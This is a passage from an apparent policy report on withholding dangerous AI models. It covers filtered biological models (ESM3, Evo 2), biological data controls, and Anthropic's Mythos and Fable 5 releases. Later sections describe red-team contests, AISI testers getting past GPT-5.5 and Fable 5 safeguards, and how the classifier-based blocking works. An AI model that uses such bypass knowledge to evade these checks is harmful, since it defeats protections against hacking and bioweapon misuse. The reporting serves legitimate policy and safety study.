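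But the principle is permissive, because it treats open and closed models of equal ability alike even though nobody can monitor or recall downloaded weights. It also sets no fixed limit on ability. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a closed model that it had already judged to be below its danger level, but Moonshot compares its model with whatever the leading companies have released, so each better release permits stronger open models. Moonshot's standard delays those models, which gives defenders a head start of some months.

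The short gap between the hosted service and the published weights could have served as a safety check, because it was Moonshot's last chance to withhold the weights. For K3, the British and American testers published their preliminary findings within that gap. AISI published its findings on K3.1 Pro about five weeks after the weights were released, when people already had copies.

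## ESM3 and Evo 2: biological models released in part

Developers of biological models removed risky material from training data before Moonshot did so with Kimi. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, published one small model from its ESM3 family after removing virus data from that model's training data. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, and its partners announced Evo 2. They published every size of the model, but trained them all without data on viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

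ESM3 learns from proteins and Evo 2 mainly from DNA, both of which biologists write as strings of letters. Each model learns by predicting hidden letters. Because evolution tends to preserve sequences that work, this teaches the model which sequences are likely to function. Scientists can then use it to estimate whether a mutation would be harmful, or to propose new proteins or stretches of DNA.

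These abilities are useful for designing medicines, but some biosecurity experts worry that they could also make it easier to engineer a dangerous pathogen.

### ESM3: one small open model

*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes three sizes of ESM3, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. The larger ones are considerably better. In one of the developers' comparisons, the three sizes solved about 14%, 34% and 45% of a set of difficult protein-design tasks after the same kind of further training.

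EvolutionaryScale published the weights of ESM3-open, a 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3, and offered the ESM3 family through an API. At first it gave priority for API access to applicants whose projects seemed most likely to advance science. In January 2025 it opened the API as a public beta, with a free preview of some models for a limited time.

The original licence for ESM3-open, which accompanied EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, allowed only individuals and noncommercial organisations to use the model, and only for noncommercial purposes. They could not offer it as a service, or use it to develop drugs or train a similar model.

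EvolutionaryScale gave clearer reasons for publishing the small model than for holding back the large ones. In its launch announcement, *ESM3*, it argued that sharing models speeds up research and helps people understand and reduce the risks. It did not describe the larger models as too dangerous to publish. It did say that it was developing specialised versions for drug design, which, together with the licence terms, suggests that it also had commercial interests to protect. ESM3 is therefore a doubtful example of withholding a large model for safety, though the filtering of the small model was much more clearly a safety measure.

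**What the filter removed**

The developers removed virus proteins from ESM3-open's training data, along with some proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. This came to 10.6 million sequences out of billions. The developers also removed about 14% of the keywords that users could put in a prompt, because these related to viruses or toxins.

To measure the effect of the filtering, they compared ESM3-open with a model of the same size that they had trained on unfiltered data. One test measured how closely each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). For virus proteins, the average was 0.28 for the unfiltered model and 0.17 for ESM3-open, which is about as good as a crude rule that uses no information about the specific protein. For other proteins, the average barely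 changed, from 0.46 to 0.45.

The filter removed most of the first ability but had much less effect on predicting the shapes of virus proteins, where accuracy fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. ESM3-open therefore still contains some information about viruses.

An older statistical method did better than the unfiltered small model on the mutation test for virus proteins, so publishing the model unfiltered may have added little risk. But filtering did very little harm to the model's other uses, which makes it easier to justify as a precaution.

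EvolutionaryScale also asked outside scientists to review the release, and gave them the model and a detailed report on its risk tests. They all agreed that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks. This was closer to publication review than anything OpenAI had arranged for GPT-2, although EvolutionaryScale organised the review itself and asked about the smallest model after applying the filter.

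**What people can use now**

Biohub, a nonprofit biomedical research organisation, now offers the ESM models. According to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, ESM3-open has the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including commercial use. Biohub has thus dropped the restrictions on how people may use the model but still keeps the virus data out of its training data.

In May 2026, Biohub (2026) published the weights of newer protein models, ESMC and ESMFold2, under the same licence. ESMC has 6 billion parameters, over four times as many as ESM3-open, but it is a different kind of model, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The release did not include the weights of the larger ESM3 models. EvolutionaryScale had listed public weights only for ESM3-open.

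Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* says that a safety team assessed each part of the 2026 release before it came out, partly by comparing it with similar open models and tools. The comparison is a marginal-risk test, like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Biohub also tested how much the models would help with particular tasks relevant to misuse.

Biohub's free hosted platform is more restrictive than its downloads. It detects and limits the use of keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins, and researchers who need them can apply for wider access. A review may take up to 30 days, according to Biohub's *Request for Research Access*. Such guardrails protect most when the hosted service is the only way to use a model, but ESMC and ESMFold2 can also be downloaded.

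### Evo 2: every size published, some viruses left out

A protein model learns from the parts of the genome that carry instructions for proteins, which make up about 2% of human DNA. Evo 2 learns from more than 128,000 whole genomes, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The developers released both the 7-billion- and 40-billion-parameter versions, along with the training code and dataset.

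Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. The exclusion is broad, covering viruses that make people ill, viruses of crops and livestock, and many that nobody considers a weapon. A broad category is easier to apply than a judgment about each virus, but it takes more away from legitimate users.

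The developers then checked whether excluding the data had worked. Evo 2 was bad at predicting the excluded kind of genome. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, they found no correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations. ScienceBlog, describing the version of the paper that *Nature* published in March 2026, reports that when the team tried to get the model to produce harmful virus proteins, the results were "effectively random".

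In the developers' tests, the exclusion reduced the targeted capability far more than Moonshot's removal of hacking material did. One likely reason is that Evo 2 was trained only on genetic sequences, so it had less other knowledge to compensate for the missing data than a general model that can read and program.

Independent work in 2025 and 2026, including a study summarised in Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the data exclusion may stop working once others can retrain the model. The developers' results are good evidence about Evo 2 as they released it, but weaker evidence about the risk of publishing its weights. OpenAI had faced the same problem with gpt-oss and tried to estimate the worst case before release. The larger ESM3 models are less exposed to this problem as long as they stay on a server.

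The viruses that Evo 2's developers kept in its training data have been useful to researchers. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes a study in which scientists used AI models, including Evo 2, to design viruses that infect bacteria. Some of the designs worked in the laboratory. *Science* published the study, but according to Scientific American, a preprint had been public since September 2025. A journal that wanted to restrict the results would have been much too late, as *Science* and *Nature* were with some of the bird flu findings.

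### Grading the data

If leaving data out makes a biological model less dangerous, then access to that data is worth controlling. In 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI such as bioweapons development. They were at a meeting marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had discussed how to make early genetic engineering safe.

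Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) took up the idea in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. Their co-authors include Thomas Inglesby and Michael Imperiale, who had both taken part in the bird flu debate. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which has some of the same authors, sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical work with pathogens. The levels sort types of pathogen data by how much each would probably contribute to dangerous abilities if someone trained an AI model on it.

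Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that the 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, they endorsed data controls, and the levels came afterwards as a way to design those controls. The distinction matters because agreeing that some data need protection is much easier than agreeing on which data.

In 2003, journal editors doubted that any list could capture what was too dangerous to publish. The data levels are an attempt at such a list, though for a narrower purpose. Editors have to imagine everything a reader might do with a paper, but a developer can train one model with a type of data and another without it, then compare them, which is roughly what EvolutionaryScale did in its tests.

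Most data would remain open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, puts the share that the scheme would restrict at an estimated 1%. Pannu also worked on Evo 2, so the proposal draws on direct experience of excluding data, but some of the people recommending the approach are judging their own earlier work.

Because the proposed controls apply only to newly created data, the scheme would do more about future models than about present ones.

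### Managing access to the models

Carter, writing for NTI in January 2026, proposes controlling access to the tools instead of the data. Under this proposal for managed access, a form of trusted access, the checks on users become stricter as a tool becomes riskier. It gives developers guidance on assessing a tool's risk, deciding who counts as a legitimate user and verifying applicants' identities. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, treats managed access and the data levels as complementary.

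Managed access and data controls cover different failures. Managed access can limit who uses a hosted model such as the large ESM3, but it comes too late for Evo 2, whose weights anyone can copy. Data controls could still make the next model harder to build, provided the important data are new and their holders enforce the rules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, lists data levels alongside testing before release, access controls and monitoring during use, and recommends using several safeguards together.

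*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that governments should use an embargo period before a powerful biological model becomes widely available. During that time, evaluators would consider both what the model can already do and what it might be able to do with additional biological data. This would address the main weakness in the Evo 2 checks and give the delay a definite task, which the four-week delay to the milk paper lacked.

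Judd (2026) proposes in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that access to American biological data be managed, largely because so much of it sits in separate, incompatible collections rather than to restrict access. A shared system with vetted users might let some researchers see more than they can now. That seems plausible for data that institutions already keep to themselves, but it would not help people who lost access to data that would otherwise have been public.

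### What researchers could lose

Vaccine makers and people who track outbreaks are among those with the best reasons to want virus data. For example, BioNTech and InstaDeep used an earlier open ESM model to look for dangerous variants of the COVID virus. According to EvolutionaryScale's launch announcement, they flagged all 16 variants of concern before the WHO designated them.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), also from the University of Virginia, calls the case for both proposals compelling. But it asks how the data levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic, when scientists urgently needed information about a new and dangerous virus.

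Supporters reply that the restrictions would be narrow. Axios reports that they think only data that materially increase the potential for misuse need protection. The proposal for the data levels also warns governments to be wary of putting up barriers. This is a good answer for most biologists, whose data would stay open, but it is less comforting for virologists because the restricted 1% could include a large share of the data they need.

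A vetted researcher could still apply, but Biohub's 30-day limit, while tolerable for a planned study, is very long at the start of an outbreak. Officials could reduce the delay by approving outbreak researchers in advance, but they would have to do so in many countries, which was one of the reasons the bird flu plan failed.

Rivera and Mackelprang (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*. They worry about how restrictions affect beneficial research, and argue that it is unclear what managed access should look like until someone defines the threats it is meant to prevent. The 2026 proposals partly address this objection by grading particular types of data and tools, but they still depend on good evidence about which data produce which abilities. The ESM3 results suggest that guessing is unreliable, since the same filter had a large effect on one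 virus-related skill and a small effect on another.

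## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said that it would not sell it to the public. About 50 organisations would use the model to look for security flaws in software. Everyone else could keep using Anthropic's older models and, nine days later, a new one, Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic admitted was weaker than Mythos Preview.

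Anthropic said outright that it was withholding Mythos Preview largely because of what the model could do to other people's computers. Earlier developers had been vaguer about danger when they held a model back. Meta had not finished testing the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, and EvolutionaryScale never called its larger ESM3 models too dangerous to publish.

### What Anthropic decided and why

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, was the company's first for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually strong, so Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before letting its staff use it widely, to gain some assurance that it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February. In testing, the model found and exploited zero-day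 vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's developers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and it could do so without human help.

Anthropic reasoned that the skill defenders use to find and fix flaws also lets attackers find and exploit them, so a general release could speed up attacks as well as repairs. It therefore gave the model first to a small group working on defence. The head start would be useful only if the group could fix a good number of flaws before other people had a similar model.

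Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the requirements of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company assesses the most severe risks from its models. Under the policy, Anthropic had considered chemical and biological weapons, harmful behaviour by the model itself, and the automation of research, but not hacking. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it thought the risk would stay low even after a general release.

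Acting outside the policy let Anthropic respond to a danger the policy did not cover. It also left outsiders unable to predict the decision or to tell what would lead Anthropic to withhold a model again. When Anthropic explained the decision, it gave no test score or skill level at which hacking ability becomes a reason to withhold a model. OpenAI had set no such threshold for GPT-2 either.

The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a much more capable model changes its view of the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this discussion came late, because partners had the model well before 7 April. Anthropic's launch announcement confirms that many of them had been using it for several weeks. The complaint therefore seems right about the dates, if giving a model to selected partners counts as releasing it.

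### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the programme for its partners Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists as launch partners nine other technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

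This is trusted access, and it resembles what the NSABB wanted for the bird flu papers in 2011. The public got the conclusions in a long system card, and approved users got the model. US officials could not set up such a scheme for the papers in four months. Anthropic had partners using the model within six weeks of its own staff first using it. It was sharing a service it could switch off, and it chose the recipients itself without waiting for several governments to agree on them.

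Anthropic also withheld details of the flaws that the model found. It followed the same computer-security practice as Microsoft's protein team, with the usual time limit: publication after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if the fix comes sooner. For flaws that nobody had fixed, it published a hash, a short code computed from the written details. The hash reveals nothing about the flaw, but anyone can later use it to check that Anthropic had written up the finding before publishing the hash and has not changed the details since. Redacted papers offer no such check, though a hash doesn't show that the finding was correct.

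The condition for ending the restriction was less exact. Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale, but it wanted to sell models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reports that this was part of the purpose of Opus 4.7, released on 16 April. Security professionals could apply for an exemption if the new safeguards interfered with their legitimate work.

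Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether the condition had been met. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. One week later, after the public had waited nine weeks, it released a public Mythos-class model with new guardrails (Fortune, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

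### Unauthorised users on the first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people outside the programme, in a private online forum, had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source said they had not used it for cybersecurity purposes, and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

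Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors' systems. Jungco reports in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the company had no evidence the activity had spread further.

The intrusion did no known harm, but it exposed a weakness in this kind of withholding. Because the users had reached a hosted model, Anthropic could in principle shut them out, which Meta could not do to people who had copied the first LLaMA weights. However, a developer has to notice such users before it can shut them out, and these users had access for two weeks before the press reported it. Anthropic's statement refers to the press report, not to anything its own monitoring had caught.

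*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each organisation Anthropic added made a leak more likely. That risk is hard to answer, because Glasswing needed many partners to repair much software. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but this is a guess.

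### GPT-5.5 and the size of the gap

Within about a month of the Mythos announcement, the UK's AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. AISI had tested both models on self-contained exercises in which the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. On the hardest of these, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The difference is within the margin of error. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert-level tasks, so its score changed by more than the gap between the two models.

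AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 later succeeded in two of ten. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and the models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system.

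How much Anthropic protected people by withholding the model depends on which available model it is compared with. Opus 4.7, the best model Anthropic was selling, scored 48.6% on the expert exercises, 20 percentage points below Mythos Preview. That is a large gap, but Mythos Preview seemed to add almost no ability beyond what OpenAI was selling.

But Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that the public version of GPT-5.5 had strict guardrails, and that only vetted defenders could get versions with fewer. OpenAI was blocking certain content for everyone, while Anthropic was limiting who could use Mythos at all. When AISI tested OpenAI's guardrails, its researchers needed only six hours to develop a way around them that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from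 checking how well the final version held up.

**The newer version**

AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in training. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by AISI, reports that this version completed the corporate network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

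With only ten attempts, the difference between six successes and three could be partly luck, but other tests point the same way. The research group Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead (1 to 5 months), though the ranges overlap.

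Epoch AI also explains why people had disagreed. Some early comparisons used an older, weaker version than the one Glasswing partners received in April, so the reports of a tie were accurate only for the version tested. Several of the tests were also too easy for both models to show a difference.

Mythos Preview's head start was shorter than Anthropic had expected. According to Axios, the company estimated at launch that another developer would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Epoch AI's central estimates suggest that Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by perhaps four or five months. AISI sees these skills as a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently, so rivals did not need to aim for them.

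### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported in a 22 May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in the two most serious classes. Anthropic gave no total of the partners' repairs, but Mozilla reported fixing 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

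There are better figures for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. A possible flaw has to pass through several stages before anyone is safer. Someone confirms that it is real and reports it to the volunteers or companies who maintain the program, and the maintainers then write a patch. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's count of reports and patches on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November:

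| Flaws in open-source software, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and about 12% by November. The November figure includes flaws that other Claude models found, so not all of the progress is due to Mythos Preview. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws by May, of which maintainers had patched 75.

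In May Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: most of the 90-day periods had not yet run out, it was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had made without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded (some had asked it to slow down). The first explanation was reasonable then, but by late August the 90 days had passed for every flaw in the May count. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover fewer than 40% of those flaws. Some fixes are surely missing from the count, but the maintainers' lack of time looks like the main problem.

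A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic notes that its count does not measure how widely patches have been installed, and no published number does.

**Checks on the numbers**

In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, compared Anthropic's published figures with one another. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 202 fixes in the detailed ledger, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. He also found that Claude rated flaws as more serious than the maintainers did. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. This matters for the headline figures because they rely heavily on the model's own ratings for flaws that humans have not yet reviewed.

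External security firms have reviewed some of the findings, and by November they had judged 94% of those to be real. But "real" here includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The longer findings wait for review, the more often this will happen.

**Was the withheld model necessary?**

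Some of these flaws might have been found without Mythos Preview. The number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, according to Epoch AI. But the organisations had also suddenly begun spending far more on looking for flaws. The startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview.

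The code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a hard test because its maintainers had already checked it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview reported five flaws, of which one was a real but minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were dangerous. This saves reviewers' time, which defenders were shortest of.

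Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, led to more confirmed repairs than the withheld model did in open-source software, at least at first. Business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in about three weeks. These companies were fixing their own code and did not have to persuade volunteers to do it, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves. It suggests that the number of repairs depended more on who fixed the code than on which model found the flaws.

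### The charge that it was marketing

In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, called the announcement "very much a PR play" and added that it had worked, because reporters were repeating the company's claims uncritically. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing". His view deserves less weight because he was selling a competing model, but critics had said much the same about OpenAI and GPT-2 in 2019.

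The evidence of the model's ability is much better this time. AISI ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI drew on tests by many groups before concluding that the model's hacking skills were not just hype. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, a claim with more support than his view of the model as a whole. Epoch AI also thought a large advance in finding flaws was unproven, but it found a clear advance in exploiting them, a skill that attackers need but defenders often don't.

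Schneier's complaint about the data was stronger. He wrote in June that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the rest. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic has since released details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended, which allowed Garrity to find the mismatches. Anthropic could publish more complete totals, such as how many flaws its partners have fixed, without endangering anyone.

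None of this establishes Anthropic's motive. The announcement publicised Anthropic as the maker of the most powerful model, and would have done so whether or not the danger was real. Anthropic could perhaps have run the programme with less publicity, but it could not have kept the model secret, because Fortune had already revealed its existence after the company left details in a publicly accessible database. The AI researcher Gary Marcus argues in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that outsiders cannot separate justified alarm from advertising while companies alone decide what to release, so he wants government oversight.

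### The charge that Anthropic lacked computing power

Another explanation is that Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve the model to everyone. Adepu's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI told its investors this. The Decoder raised the same possibility after the GPT-5.5 results, because OpenAI was already selling a model of apparently similar ability.

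Users complained that Opus 4.6 was getting worse and suspected Anthropic of moving computing power to Mythos. Anthropic told them that it had made no changes for the purpose of redirecting computing resources. That leaves open whether it had enough computing power to serve Mythos Preview to all of its customers in April.

A shortage of computing power would explain why only a few organisations had access, but not why Anthropic restricted them to security work or why its later public model blocked dangerous biology and hacking requests. A company that was only short of chips could have charged more or kept a waiting list. Scarce computing power may well have made the decision easier, since a company gives up less by withholding a model it could not have sold widely anyway.

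### Who got the advantage, and who chose them

Glasswing gave its members an early look at flaws in their own products, and its best-known members were among the world's largest companies. Smaller firms had to use weaker models. Lindner expected attacks using AI to hurt these firms disproportionately, because they would find it harder to keep up.

Anthropic answered that it had chosen organisations whose code many others depend on, so repairs there would also protect people who never used the model. On 2 June it announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, adding industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration something scarce, and it helps small firms that run the repaired software, though not with the code they write themselves. Anthropic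 had reached about 200 organisations, and it acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools.

The programme also gave Anthropic a lot of power. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful ways to break into almost every well-known software project. It adds that people had much more reason to steal the model. In November, Anthropic said that it and its security partners had confirmed many flaws but, for lack of capacity, had not yet reported them to the maintainers. This backlog makes the problem worse because Anthropic's records of the flaws are also worth stealing until maintainers fix them.

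Schneier and Lie (2026) argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a democratic society should not leave such choices to a profit-making company. Anthropic partly agrees. It wrote at launch that an independent body bringing together companies and the public sector might be the best home for the work in the medium term. The NSABB was in some ways such a body for life-science papers.

The US government influenced access without any such body. In April the White House urged Anthropic not to give the model to more organisations, on national security grounds, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios. Anthropic said it expanded access in June after several weeks of close work with the government and others. Later that month a US export order shut down other versions of Mythos. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some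 early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access to the preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access. In 2012, officials had worried that restricting the bird flu papers would make other governments feel similarly shut out.

In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into one level of a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams can now apply for the level that suits their work, instead of depending on Anthropic to pick them.

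## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released in two forms

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms with the same weights. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, but only vetted organisations, starting with the Project Glasswing partners, could use Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 has safeguards that stop people using its full abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and Mythos 5 lacks some of them.

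This resembles the NSABB's 2011 plan for the bird flu papers, except that Anthropic did not remove the abilities from Fable 5, so they are withheld only as long as the safeguards work. Because both forms use the same model, a thief who copied the weights would have the full version. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's biology skills without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such states were making this a priority.

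Anthropic can also lift the safeguards in one area and keep the others. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards. A planned programme for biologists would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the hacking ones. By contrast, an approved reader of a full bird flu paper would have seen everything in it.

### How the safeguards work

Fable 5 relies mainly on safeguard classifiers. For hacking, a first check monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

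At launch, the classifiers covered hacking, most requests about biology and chemistry, and distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to train a copy. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of sessions involved no switch, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

Users differ widely from that average. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write reports might never see a switch, but a biologist would see one most of the time. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards were stricter than it would have liked and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It also began keeping all customers' traffic on these models for 30 days to look for misuse, including traffic from businesses whose data it had not previously kept.

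Another safeguard was meant to hinder people using Fable 5 to build competing frontier models. According to the first version of the system card, quoted in Willison (2026), users would not see this safeguard working, and it would make Fable 5 less effective in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. By 11 June Anthropic had replaced this with a switch to an Opus model, as the other safeguards did. The change was an improvement because users could tell when the safeguard was applied, as readers can tell when a paper has been redacted. The original plan was more like publishing a paper with some of its numbers secretly made less accurate.

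### What Anthropic was holding back

Mythos 5 was much better at hacking than Opus 4.8, the model that replaced it in blocked conversations. In one of Anthropic's tests, which left out some of a browser's normal defences, Mythos 5 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 70.8% and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

Even so, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk categories for hacking, which covers models that still need human help with large operations. The company added the safeguards because the test results worried it and, as with Mythos Preview, went further than its categories seemed to require.

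The decision on biology was closer. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not reach it, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It thought the model could already speed up the work of expert teams and make them more likely to succeed.

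The strongest evidence came from an exercise in defending crops against an imaginary disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert and had 16 hours to produce a plan using Mythos 5. Two of the three teams without a specialist produced better plans than all three teams with one. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six teams, a few unusually good or bad participants could account for the ranking, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reviewers in other exercises found that the model rarely produced original ideas and tended to continue with plans after identifying mistakes in them.

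Anthropic's launch announcement gave more prominence to a different test, in which models predicted whether altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. Mythos-class models beat a specialised protein model, but the system card shows that every Claude model tested since Sonnet 4.6 had done so too. Although Mythos 5 had the best results, this comparison is a poor reason for blocking biology questions in Fable 5 and sending them to Opus 4.8, which had also beaten the specialised model.

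### How well the safeguards held up

Before the launch, Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get several Claude models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses, so Anthropic did not consider the 5% success rate a serious weakness.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for bypasses. A public contest on Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, received about 100,000 attempts, which the company estimated at roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody found a universal bypass, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, though two people got past the safeguards on single tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 drew only 2,000 submissions, none successful. These results offer limited reassurance about Fable 5, because the larger contest tested a different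 model and contestants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, as real attackers might.

The UK's AISI got further. Within a few hours, its testers got the model to answer individual questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. AISI warned that these results were interim and did not measure how strong the safeguards were compared with those on other models. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released Fable 5.

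Another outside tester reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful questions it was asked in single messages, even when the tester used 30 publicly known bypass techniques. The two findings are compatible because safeguards can stop every published technique and still fail against specialists who develop a new one.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but did not expect them to be perfect. It planned to repair them quickly if someone published a universal bypass. This is a reasonable plan for a hosted model, as long as Anthropic notices the attack in time.

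### The export controls of June 2026

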